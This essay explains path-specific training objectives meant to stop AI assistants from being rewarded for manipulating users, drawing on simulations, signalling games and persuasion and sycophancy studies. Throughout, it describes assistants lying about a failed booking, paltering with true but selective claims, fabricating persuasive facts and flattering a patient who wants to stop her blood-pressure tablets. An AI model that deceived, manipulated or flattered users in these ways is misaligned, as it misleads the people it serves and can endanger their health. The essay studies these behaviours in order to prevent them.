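Ordinary training favours the lie, because it gains more from the user's pleasant false belief than it loses on the check. When the developer holds the user's belief at its default value, the false belief adds nothing to the score, and admitting the error scores highest.

The change also shows up in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of the causal test of intention, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates. If the user were guaranteed to believe in the booking whatever the assistant wrote, admitting the error would score 0.9 (0.4 plus 0.5), against 0.6 for the lie. An assistant that lies under ordinary training would then do better by admitting the error, so by this test it intends to create the belief. Under the path-specific score, a guaranteed belief makes no difference,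 because the score never uses the belief that the reply produces.

In the example, the reply affects the rating only through the user's belief, so holding that belief fixed makes the rating constant. Without the check, all three replies would score 0.2 and the assistant would learn nothing from them. A path-specific objective needs some part of the reward that the reply can affect without going through the user's mind, and the quality of that part limits the quality of the objective.

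Although the check alone would rank the three replies in the same order, the rating is useful when some of it does not depend on the user's belief. Suppose the user writes in Portuguese and adds 0.1 to the rating of any reply in Portuguese, whatever he believes about his flight. The path-specific score keeps this 0.1 because it reaches the rating along an approved path, but the program that compares the reply with the booking record would miss it. Much of the value of ratings comes from details like this that developers would not think to check for. The difficulty for an assistant is that most of what makes a reply good or bad depends on the reader's understanding of it.

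The check can also have gaps, like the filter that Williams and colleagues tried in booking help. Suppose the check awards 0.4 to talking the user out of the trip, since the reply makes no false statement. The ordinary scores are then 0.5 for admitting the error, 0.6 for the lie and 0.7 for talking the user out of the trip, so training would favour the last. The path-specific scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. Talking the user out of the trip no longer has an advantage, but because the scores tie, training doesn't favour honesty either. Holding the belief fixed removes the reward for a pleasant false belief however the assistant produces it, which a filter cannot do.

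### Influence without an incentive

Proposition 1 guarantees that the assistant has no incentive to control the user's state of mind, but the assistant still influences it. In the example, admitting the error leaves the user disappointed and better informed, and both are changes in the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their method from proposals that train agents to leave parts of the world unchanged, which would prevent an assistant from answering questions if those parts included its users' beliefs.

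Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a small game in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An agent trained on ordinary reward pushes the person and takes the short way. For the path-specific objective, Farquhar and colleagues make the person's position the delicate state and hold it at its current value. Pushing now gains nothing, because the scoring treats the person as still on the path, so the agent takes the long way. They stress that the lower reward is not a mistake, because the reward function did not include everything they cared about.

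If the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. Its average reward rose to 1.43. It averaged 0.9 on a corrected reward that subtracted 11 for each push, compared with 1 for an agent that never pushed the person and minus 1 for the agent trained on ordinary reward. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to changes it had no reason to cause.

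The same flexibility is more of a concern with an assistant. Suppose an assistant accidentally gives a user a false impression in its first reply. When it writes the second, the false impression is part of the current state, and the default for the second turn probably leaves it in place. A second reply that builds on the false impression could then score well. Although the assistant would have no incentive to create the misunderstanding, it might also have none to correct it.

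Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes instrumental control incentives from impact incentives. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if it tends to influence that variable, whether the influence is useful to it or only a side effect. A path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive but can leave an impact incentive in place.

Deliberate-looking influence can also return through a proxy. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive over one variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose the developer in the booking case counts a request as closed when the user stops asking for a flight, and treats this as robust state because it appears in the system's log. Users also stop asking when someone has talked them out of the trip. If the diagram shows the reply affecting the log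 directly and omits the route through the user's mind, holding his beliefs fixed does not hold the log fixed, and the assistant earns reward for changing his mind. The proposition still holds for the developer's diagram, but it does little to protect the user.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective on a larger problem, a simulated content recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had designed to study how learning systems change their users. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step it draws a sample of users, and a small neural network picks an article type for each. A user clicks with a probability set by their preference for that type, and each click earns a reward of 1. Users who click become more loyal, so the simulation draws their type more often. All users become slightly more interested in the article type they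 have just seen.

A population of recommenders learns in parallel. Each improves its own predictions, and every 10 steps copies of the best ones replace the worst. This rewards influencing users, since a recommender scores better and is copied more when its users become more predictable. Without intervention, the recommenders gradually attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable.

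Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. They treated preferences as delicate and calculated the score as if preferences had followed a default course. They set this course in three ways: preferences stayed at their starting values, took the values that random recommendations would have produced, or changed gradually according to a simple rule. The first option corresponds to the recommender that Everitt and colleagues had sketched earlier, so that proposal is a special case of the path-specific objective.

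Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences. The version based on random recommendations, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as the most correct, did slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not drop noticeably. Farquhar and colleagues had deliberately left the recommenders free to influence loyalty, and it changed at about the same rate as before. The extra calculation increased training time by less than 15 percent.

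The drift did not stop, though. Even recommenders that chose articles at random changed their users' preferences, because in this simulation seeing an article makes people more interested in its topic. Accurate recommenders caused more drift than random ones because they showed people the same topic repeatedly.

The results for an earlier remedy show the same effect. Krueger and colleagues had proposed context swapping, which moves each recommender to a different set of users at every step so that it benefits less from the changes it causes. In the runs by Farquhar and colleagues, context swapping slowed learning at first and so produced less drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate and drift ended up higher, so a shorter experiment would have wrongly suggested that context swapping reduces drift.

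The experiment is good evidence that the calculation works as the proof predicts when the designers know the environment's causal structure and can simulate the alternative course of events exactly. It is much weaker evidence about people. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that exposure increases interest, which is why interests drift under random recommendations, but real users sometimes get bored. The agent also chooses one of only 10 article types, while an assistant writes text that can change a reader's beliefs in far more ways.

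### Stability

The random recommender changed people's preferences even though it had no incentive to. Whether removing the incentive makes the user safe therefore depends on whether the delicate state is stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but can be fumbled with at random, or used as a mallet, without opening.

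They also borrow a distinction from computer security. A program that makes people type out a phrase before it deletes their files protects them from accidents, but not from an intruder, who will type the phrase. In their sense, such a system is safe but not secure. A path-specific objective suits states like this because it removes the motive to attack the state and relies on the state to withstand accidents. User preferences in the simulated recommender do not withstand accidents, since every article a user sees shifts their tastes a little.

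Stability is also hard to establish. One example of ordinary behaviour with a bad result shows that a state is unstable, but no comparable example could rule instability out, because a manipulable state is by definition one that some sequence of actions can harm, and an agent with no motive could still hit on that sequence. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is a matter of degree, and that a case for it has to rest on evidence about how an agent is likely to behave. They think it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures. They suggest political beliefs as an example of the second kind, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions.

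The argument about political beliefs is weaker for assistants than it may look. People withstand influence from many directions partly because the influences cancel out. A single assistant has the same habits in every conversation, so if hundreds of millions of people use it, an unintended slant pushes them all the same way.

A system with no incentive to change its users can still change them systematically. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content, given his present views, would also radicalise him. A recommender rewarded only for matching his present interests would show him that content, and would radicalise him as reliably as if it had been trying to. They call such cases incentivised side effects. An assistant could produce them too, since clear and confident answers may earn reward along approved paths and, over months, lead users to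 stop checking what they read. As with the recommenders, a more accurate assistant might cause more of this change, because users have better reason to trust it.

Some researchers prefer a broader notion of incentive for this reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) counts accidental side effects among an agent's incentives for influence. It notes that the narrower notion assumes side effects are generally less harmful than direct influence, and it identifies stability as the formal version of that assumption. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what a developer should measure. On the narrow view, the developer's main task is to ensure that training doesn't reward changes in the user's mind, while on the broad view the developer also has to find out how users actually change.

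Some parts of a user's mind are probably more stable than others. If a reliable check rewards an assistant for accuracy, a user's belief about whether a booking went through is fairly safe, because the assistant's ordinary behaviour will usually correct it. Attachment to the assistant is less safe, because patience and warmth may be enough to produce it, and an assistant can have both without being rewarded for attachment. Farquhar and colleagues propose using agents trained on path-specific objectives to study incentivised side effects, since these agents have no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state that could confound the results. For assistants, such a study would have to follow the same users for a long time, because the changes in each conversation may be as small as the shift in taste from a single article.

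## Persuasion that informs and manipulates in the same words

A program can check an assistant's report of a booking against the booking tool's record without relying on what the user believes. Most questions have no such record. Someone who asks how a mortgage works, or what a court ruling means for his lease, wants the reply to change his beliefs. An informative reply and a misleading one both affect the rating by changing those beliefs, so a developer cannot reward only the informative one just by choosing which arrows of the causal diagram to approve.

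### An answer that works only through belief

In an invented example, a user asks whether a supplement he has just bought will help his painful knee. One small trial found some benefit and several larger trials found none. If the assistant reports these results correctly, he rates the answer 0.6. If it misleadingly says that research supports the supplement, he rates the answer 0.7 because he likes the news. Both ratings depend entirely on what he believes after reading. He would have rated a neutral default reply 0.3.

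If the developer treats the user's beliefs as delicate state and removes the path through them from the objective, both answers score 0.3. Every other reply also scores 0.3, even an irrelevant one, so the assistant learns nothing from training on this score. If the developer approves the path, the scores are the ordinary ratings, and the misleading answer scores 0.1 higher.

A separate check on the facts could break the tie, as the comparison with the record did for the failed booking. But the assistant would then learn only from the check and not from the user's rating, although the user is the one who knows whether the answer was clear and dealt with his question.

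A path-specific effect includes or excludes each arrow of the causal diagram as a whole, so it cannot separate informing from misleading when both travel along the same arrow. A developer who wants to reward informing but not misleading has to redraw the diagram so that the two travel along different arrows.

### Two signalling games

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* shows the same difficulty in two games that use no language. In each game, a signaller knows something that the other player does not, and the other player sees the signaller's move before moving. The researchers trained only the signaller and kept the other player's strategy fixed.

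In the first game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it chooses whether to defend or retreat. The other player wants to attack only a weak opponent, and he attacks when he sees a retreat. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A weak signaller earns 1 if it retreats, because it is attacked, and 2 if it defends, because it is not. Ordinary training therefore produces a signaller that always defends, and the other player mistakes weak signallers for strong ones.

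For the path-specific objective, the researchers deleted the arrow from the signaller's move to the other player's move. The signaller could then earn only the reward of 1 for a move that suited its type, so it learned to retreat when weak, which is the honest policy. This worked because the part of the reward that did not depend on the other player's mind happened to favour honesty.

The second game has no such part. X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Y is 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The signaller sees both and sends a number. The listener sees only the number sent and bets on the value of X. The signaller earns a reward when the bet is right, but when Y is 1 it can earn more if the listener bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. A signaller that lies whenever Y is 1 still sends the right number nine times in ten. A guess would be right one time in three, so the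 listener does best by betting on the number it receives.

Ordinary training produces the signaller that lies occasionally. The path-specific objective removes the signaller's influence on the bet, which is its only way to earn anything, so every policy scores the same and the signaller learns nothing. The researchers conclude that, in general, path-specific objectives stop an agent from learning to deceive a person who gives it feedback, and also from learning to persuade, teach or coordinate with that person.

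They compared the objective with shielding, a method that leaves the reward unchanged and checks the agent's policy instead. Training starts from a reference policy that the developer knows is safe. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward and tests whether it is deceptive in any possible situation. If the new policy passes, it becomes the reference. Otherwise, the agent keeps the old one.

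| Training | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest reward | Deceptive, highest reward |
| Path-specific objective | Honest, best reward an honest agent can get | Not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Honest, best reward an honest agent can get | Honest, best reward an honest agent can get |

Under the test for deception, an agent deceives another player if it intentionally causes that player's decision and the player has a false belief that the agent does not share. A player counts as believing something if he acts as though he had observed it, and would have acted differently had he observed that it was false. The test does not require the agent's signal to be false, so an agent that misled its listener by choosing which truths to tell would also count as deceptive.

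Shielding does better in these games because they are very small. The researchers acknowledge that each game lasts a single step, that one can work out the best policies without training, and that the test covers every possible situation. They also acknowledge that they do not know whether shielding reliably finds good policies in general. Nobody can list every situation an assistant might face, or directly observe what each user believes.

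Williams and colleagues used a filter to veto harmful training conversations. For an assistant, this is roughly equivalent to a shield, but the filter judged finished conversations one at a time, while a shield tests a whole policy before the agent adopts it. A shield would probably have stopped the therapy model, whose replies became more extreme than any the filter had let through. It would not have stopped the booking model from talking users out of their trips if it had used the filter's standard of harm.

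### Facts as a means of persuasion

The signaller in these games can send only a single move or number, while an assistant can send paragraphs of evidence. Two large sets of experiments with people suggest that most persuasive power comes from evidence, so a developer who approved the evidence as harmless and cut the rest would leave most of that power in place.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults and had language models argue for set positions on 707 political issues. They instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The most persuasive strategy was supplying facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their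 views before arguing both did worse than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The second set compared models with skilled human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The researchers then limited the models to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters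 who had meanwhile practised against them.

This limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so it does not isolate the effect of the claims. But other evidence also suggests that the claims matter. When the researchers analysed words and claims together, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words.

The limit also lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell roughly half as much. If an assistant's reward includes how much users think they have learned, replies with more claims will tend to get a higher reward.

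A model can make more claims while a smaller share of them are accurate. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues judged 81 percent of 466,769 claims accurate, but changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and had the open models they had tuned themselves send that reply. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

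The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The 2026 study similarly found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

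Falsehood could therefore be an incentivised side effect, in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. Training that rewards persuasive replies would reward making many claims, and some of the extra claims would be false. Readers are unlikely to notice the false ones. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

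These models were instructed to persuade, and the experiments did not involve training them on users' satisfaction, so the results do not show that training on ratings leads an assistant to persuade. They do show how much an assistant can change beliefs by supplying information, and that people's ratings do not reflect whether that information is accurate. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' average effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 points. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations with the same assistant would sustain or compound such effects.

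### Separating beliefs from feelings

Since designers choose what counts as delicate, a developer need not treat the user's mind as one block. Factual beliefs could be an approved route to the rating, with mood, trust and preferences treated as delicate. If B is the user's factual beliefs and F is everything else in his mind, the score for reply a with default reply ā is

score(a) = U(a, B_a, F_ā)

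This is the rating he would give if he had the beliefs that the actual reply produces and the feelings that the default reply would have produced.

In the knee example, suppose his rating is the sum of the 0.3 he would have given anyway, an amount for believing that he now knows where he stands, and an amount for his mood. Two more replies test the method. The selective reply accurately describes the one small trial that found a benefit and leaves out the larger trials. The warm reply gives the correct answer, sympathizes with his pain and praises him for checking the evidence.

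| Reply | Effect of feeling informed | Effect of mood | Rating | Score with feelings at default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | +0.35 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| False | +0.35 | +0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Selective | +0.35 | +0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Correct, warm | +0.35 | +0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

This is better than cutting off the whole mind, because all four answers now score more than the default reply, so the assistant can learn to answer questions. Good news no longer earns a bonus. But the correct answer only ties with the false and selective ones, because they all leave the user feeling equally well informed.

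A misleading answer may do better than tie with an honest one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and a language model then argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.14 among those who heard the case against. They also rated its arguments as stronger. Costello and colleagues suggest that surprising claims may seem more informative, and that people may have warmed to a model that supported a theory they already found partly credible. If a misleading answer makes the user feel better informed, it scores higher than an honest one even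 with the user's feelings held at their default.

For warm framing, the split partly does what its designer would want. Sympathy and praise no longer increase the reward, so the assistant has no reason to pile them on. But some users need comfort, and encouragement might get this one to do his knee exercises. A developer who wants to reward that must decide which feelings a reply may legitimately produce, which is the kind of ranking that the concept of delicate state is meant to avoid.

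Beliefs and feelings also affect each other. People believe more of what they hear from someone they trust, and *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human-like touches such as empathic framing made a system seem more accurate and less risky, although the facts it gave were no better. If warmth raises trust and trust raises belief, approving the path through beliefs lets warmth influence the user again. The developer therefore also has to delete the arrow from trust to belief, and use the beliefs the user would have formed if he had read the actual reply but trusted the assistant only as much as he would have after the default reply.

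The developer also has to remove the arrow from belief to mood. After the correct answer, the score is then the rating a man would give if he had learned that his supplement probably does nothing but felt as if nobody had told him. No real user is in that state, so the developer has to infer the rating from people whose beliefs and feelings changed together.

### Separating content from style

The developer can divide the reply instead of the reader. Everitt, Fox and colleagues imagine two copies of a decision. Here, one copy would be the reply's content and the other would be its style, fixed at a default. The score would be the rating the user would give the same content in that default style.

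In the knee example, dividing the message removes the bonus for warmth, so the warm and plain versions of the correct answer both score 0.60. The false and selective answers still score 0.70 because the good news is part of their content. Dividing the message therefore protects less well than dividing the user's state in this case, where the problem is misleading content.

To apply the method, a developer needs to estimate how much style contributes to the rating. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024), in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration*, study a related problem. They want to estimate how the quality of a text would change if people edited a language model's suggestions differently. The standard approach estimates the average effect of a treatment, as in a drug trial. They show that this fails when the treatment is a whole text, because it requires every treatment to have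 some chance of occurring in every context, and almost any particular sequence of words has none. The estimate would also be useless, since knowing the effect of adding a sentence about a prince's proposal doesn't help anyone improve an article on animals.

They instead measure a style feature, f, such as formality. Any text can become a little more formal, whatever its subject. The incremental stylistic effect is the change in the expected outcome Y for a very small shift δ in that feature:

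ISE = lim(δ→0) (E[Y(f + δ)] − E[Y(f)]) / δ

Zhang and colleagues prove that one can estimate this from past interactions under two conditions. Every style change of interest must have some chance of occurring in each context, and the records must include everything that affected both the edit and the outcome. On three datasets, their algorithm based on this result predicted the outcomes of alternative edits better than competing methods did.

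Their treatment is a person's edits to a model's text, whereas a developer training an assistant would need the effect of the model's style on a person. One condition for estimating that effect is easier to meet, because a reply depends only on the conversation and the randomness in generating it. A developer with complete logs has therefore recorded everything that could have influenced both the reply's style and the rating. The other condition is harder to meet. An assistant that always consoles bereaved users provides no examples of plain replies to them, so the developer would have to generate such replies on purpose.

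The incremental effect is also an average for small shifts, whereas a path-specific score concerns one reply with its style replaced. A developer could approximate the score by multiplying the effect by the difference in style and subtracting the result from the rating. If the incremental effect of warmth is 0.3 per point on a scale from 0 to 1, and the warm reply about the knee is half a point warmer than the default style, the correction is 0.15, which reduces the reply's rating from 0.75 to 0.60. The same correction would be wrong for a user who dislikes sympathy from a machine.

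It is harder to decide what counts as style. Zhang and colleagues mention making text sound more confident as a possible editing strategy. Readers use an assistant's confidence to judge how far to rely on an answer, though it also seems to be a matter of tone. "This will not help" and "this probably will not help" convey different information, and an assistant that got no reward through its expressed confidence would have no incentive to be uncertain at the right times. Emphasis is equally ambiguous. The selective reply about the supplement could mention the larger trials in a subordinate clause at the end, and a developer could classify that arrangement as style or as information.

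Style also seems to matter less for persuasion than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether emphatic wording explained why models persuaded better than people. The models used fewer words such as "always" or "definitely" than people did, and fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce their advantage. Holding the style of a reply constant would not change the number of claims in it. A developer could treat length as part of style too, but short replies teach users less.

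Still, there are reasons to control style. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a neutral reply and a manipulative one. Participants readily recognised an overconfident tone, unfounded agreement and intrusive personal questions. They often missed politeness, flattery and long-windedness or took them for ordinary chatbot behaviour, especially when concentrating on a task. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it gives some reason to doubt that users would rate such replies lower. Shi and colleagues also cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, particularly with users who expressed vulnerability. Style and content are therefore connected in the model as well as in the reader, so a reward for warmth may reduce accuracy even if the developer scores accuracy separately.

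### Counting only true beliefs

The remaining option is to approve the path through a belief only when the belief is true, and otherwise to use the belief the user would have had after the default reply. If the developer also holds the user's feelings at their default, the correct answer about the supplement scores 0.65, whether its wording is plain or warm, and the false one scores 0.30. This ranks the answers correctly, but the developer needs a judge of truth other than the user.

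Such a judge exists for individual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims by using one language model to extract them from each message and another, with web search, to score their accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough for measuring averages, but the judge would need to be more reliable as part of a reward, because training would favour any false claims it missed.

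Checking claims one by one doesn't catch the selective reply, because every claim in it is true. Costello and colleagues measured how far a model can mislead people this way. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, the ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief in it by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 22.8 percent of the claims the researchers checked were false. When they also told the model to use only accurate arguments, the share of false claims fell to 5.9 percent and the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points.

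Part of this improvement came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of its original effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect largely to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The model picked out suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them, even though it had been instructed to be truthful and had not been trained to palter. An assistant rewarded for the beliefs it produced with true claims would have an incentive to get better at paltering.

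The judge therefore has to assess the conclusion that the user reaches, which is feasible for some questions. An automated fact-check run by Costello and colleagues classified 91 percent of the conspiracy theories themselves as false. One recent model, GPT-5.2, also seems to have made this kind of judgement without a separate checker. When the researchers told it to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it usually argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Only 3.6 percent of its claims were false, compared with 41 to 89 percent for three other leading models given the same instructions.

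In that study, each participant named the belief in question before the conversation, but an assistant's reply can change many beliefs that nobody has listed. The selective reply gives the user a true belief about one trial and a false one about the supplement, and it may also lead him to doubt the doctor who recommended exercise. A judge would have to anticipate these conclusions before checking them. It would also have to consider how strongly he holds them, because a warm reply could make him more certain of a sound conclusion than the evidence warrants.

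Many conclusions are neither true nor false. In both sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with political positions, and no one could certify a right answer. A developer could approve the path through factual beliefs and cut the one through political opinions. Designers sometimes deliberately keep an outcome out of an agent's reward because of the agent's role. Farquhar and colleagues compare such cases to that of judges, whom society may ask to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. An assistant in such a role would be rewarded for teaching a user true facts about immigration, whatever the user then thought of immigration policy. It might still choose facts with a slant, from habits it acquired before this training, but changing the user's opinion would not raise its score.

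Even with a reliable judge, the user's rating is still necessary because the judge can only determine whether a belief is true. An accurate summary of trials on a different supplement would pass the judge but would not help the man with the painful knee. His rating shows whether he needed the true belief he acquired. The path-specific score keeps that information without letting him reward a false belief that pleases him.

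However, the user can't be relied on to catch the judge's mistakes. In the 2026 experiments, listeners were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences cannot screen out false claims, the accuracy of persuasive systems will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy them. A false belief that the judge misses would score as well as a true one, and the user would probably feel he had learned something.

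## Flattery and the choice of default reply

A path-specific objective removes the reward for changing a user's mind, but some flattery earns a good rating without changing it. A user who already holds a mistaken view may like a reply simply because it agrees with her. That reply would still earn a good rating if the developer scored it as though her views had stayed the same, because she held the mistaken view before reading it.

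### Agreeing with what the user already thinks

The assistant has no incentive to control views that the user held before reading its reply, but it has a reason to adapt to them, which is often enough to produce flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly describes flattering replies as affirming people's beliefs and self-image without requiring them to change or reflect. In two experiments, one with hypothetical chats and one with live chats, people rated their likelihood of using the model again 13 percent higher after flattering replies.

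In an invented example, a woman takes prescribed blood-pressure tablets, feels well and wants to stop. The assistant can agree, or it can warn her that her blood pressure may rise again without her noticing and suggest that she speak to her doctor first. Based on her initial views, she would rate agreement 0.8 and the warning 0.3. Reading the reply can also change her mood and her views. Agreement pleases her, which adds 0.1 to her rating. The warning disappoints her, which subtracts 0.1, but also partly convinces her, which adds 0.3.

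| How the developer scores the reply | Agreement | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rating | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Feelings as at the start, beliefs free to change | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Whole state of mind as at the start | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Whole state of mind as after a default reply that explained the risk | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours agreement over the warning by 0.4. Holding the user's whole state of mind as it was at the start increases the gap to 0.5, so in this case the path-specific objective is worse than ordinary training. The warning got part of its rating by convincing her, which the objective does not count. Agreement gained little from influencing her, so it loses little. If the developer changes only the default reply, using the state of mind she would have had after an explanation of the risk, the objective favours the warning by 0.3.

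Some evidence suggests that honest replies change people more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants held discussions with an objective version of an assistant, a baseline version, and two versions that flattered mildly or strongly. They changed their numerical opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions. The odds that a participant became less confident were about five times as high with the objective version as with the baseline. That estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6), and the overall test for differences in lost confidence narrowly missed significance after correction.

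Agreement is a problem only where it is undeserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's preference for agreeing replies was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 percentage points among both crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena users. A developer would want to keep the reward for such agreement, and holding the user's views fixed keeps it. But among Chatbot Arena users the margin rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when much was, though among crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The preference for agreement was also stronger in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. A patient who has made up her mind about her tablets is closed to disagreement and has much at stake.

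### The pleasure of being flattered

One could reply that flattery changes the user by pleasing her, and that a developer can treat this pleasure as delicate state and remove it from the score. Flattery does change users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which flattering models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also came to see themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and "better than average". In other experiments, flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were in the right.

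A path-specific objective can remove the reward for all of these changes and, as in the knee example, the penalty for disappointing the user. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants gave the objective assistant a mean respect rating of 3.66 and the strongly flattering one 4.47. If hurt feelings account for part of that difference, holding feelings at their default would reduce it.

This correction is not enough in the example. Agreement still scores 0.8 and the warning 0.6 when only her feelings are held as they were at the start. The remaining rating for agreement comes from her judgement that the reply is right. She already held the mistaken belief that stopping was sensible before the assistant replied, so no causal path from the reply through her mind produces this judgement.

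Reward models provide a partial test because they score replies without feeling pleasure. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) studied the preference model (a kind of reward model) used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. It sometimes scored flattering replies above truthful ones. Training a model to score well on it increased two of the measured kinds of flattery, while using it to choose the best of 32 replies sampled from another model reduced two kinds. The preference model learned from the choices of people who had read the replies, so its scores may reflect their pleasure. The test therefore cannot show how much of the reward for flattery would remain without that pleasure. A developer who predicts ratings with a model trained on ordinary ratings may also bring the effect of pleasure back into the score.

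### Three recipes for the default

The three default courses in the recommender experiment follow general recipes that Farquhar and colleagues suggest for setting the delicate state.

- **Policy baseline:** choose a trustworthy default policy and work out how the delicate state would develop under it. This requires a good enough simulation of the whole system.
- **State baseline:** skip the default policy and choose a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself.
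- **Fixed state:** keep the delicate state at a recorded value, such as its initial one. This is reasonable if it would have changed little anyway.

An assistant's policy baseline could be silence. Right after a silence, the woman with the tablets still holds her original belief, so agreement scores 0.8 and the warning 0.3. A week later she may have asked a pharmacist, and the warning might score higher. Silence also differs from having no assistant, because she asked a question and may wonder why she got no answer.

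A refusal is another possible default. If the assistant wrote that it could not advise on medicines, she might infer that stopping was risky, which would raise the score of the warning. She might also be annoyed, but if that lowered her rating of every reply equally, it would not affect which one the assistant learned to give.

A developer could also use an earlier model's reply as the default, since it is easy to generate. But if the earlier model tended to agree with users, its replies would leave a mistaken user mistaken, and agreement would still score well. The remedy in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* limits the assistant's behavior by keeping its agreement with false beliefs from rising above the original model's level. A default reply from an earlier model only determines what the user believes when she judges the assistant, so training could still make agreement more common than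 it was in the earlier model.

The example shows how informative a default policy has to be. Suppose it explains the risk with probability p and otherwise leaves her views as they were. The average scores are then

agreement = 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.4p

warning = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

With these numbers, the warning scores higher only if p is above 0.625, so a default policy that explains the risk half the time would still train the assistant to agree.

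This threshold matters even more if the default is a second reply sampled from the model in training. Farquhar and colleagues interpret decoupled approval this way. Uesato and colleagues had proposed that method to stop agents from tampering with their rewards, and it collects feedback on a different action from the one the agent took. In the example, a model that starts out warning 70 percent of the time would learn to warn more often. One that starts at 50 percent would learn to warn less often, which would leave more users uninformed under the default and further increase the reward for agreement. Farquhar and colleagues also advise against letting the default depend on the current policy because the usual guarantees that training will converge would no longer apply.

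The remaining option is a default reply that always explains the risk. The path-specific objective is still useful with this default, even though a developer who can write such a reply could train the assistant to give it directly. The default can be a rough summary, and an informed user's rating adds information that the summary lacks. If two replies both mention the risk, she can tell which one dealt with her side effects and which one just repeated the leaflet.

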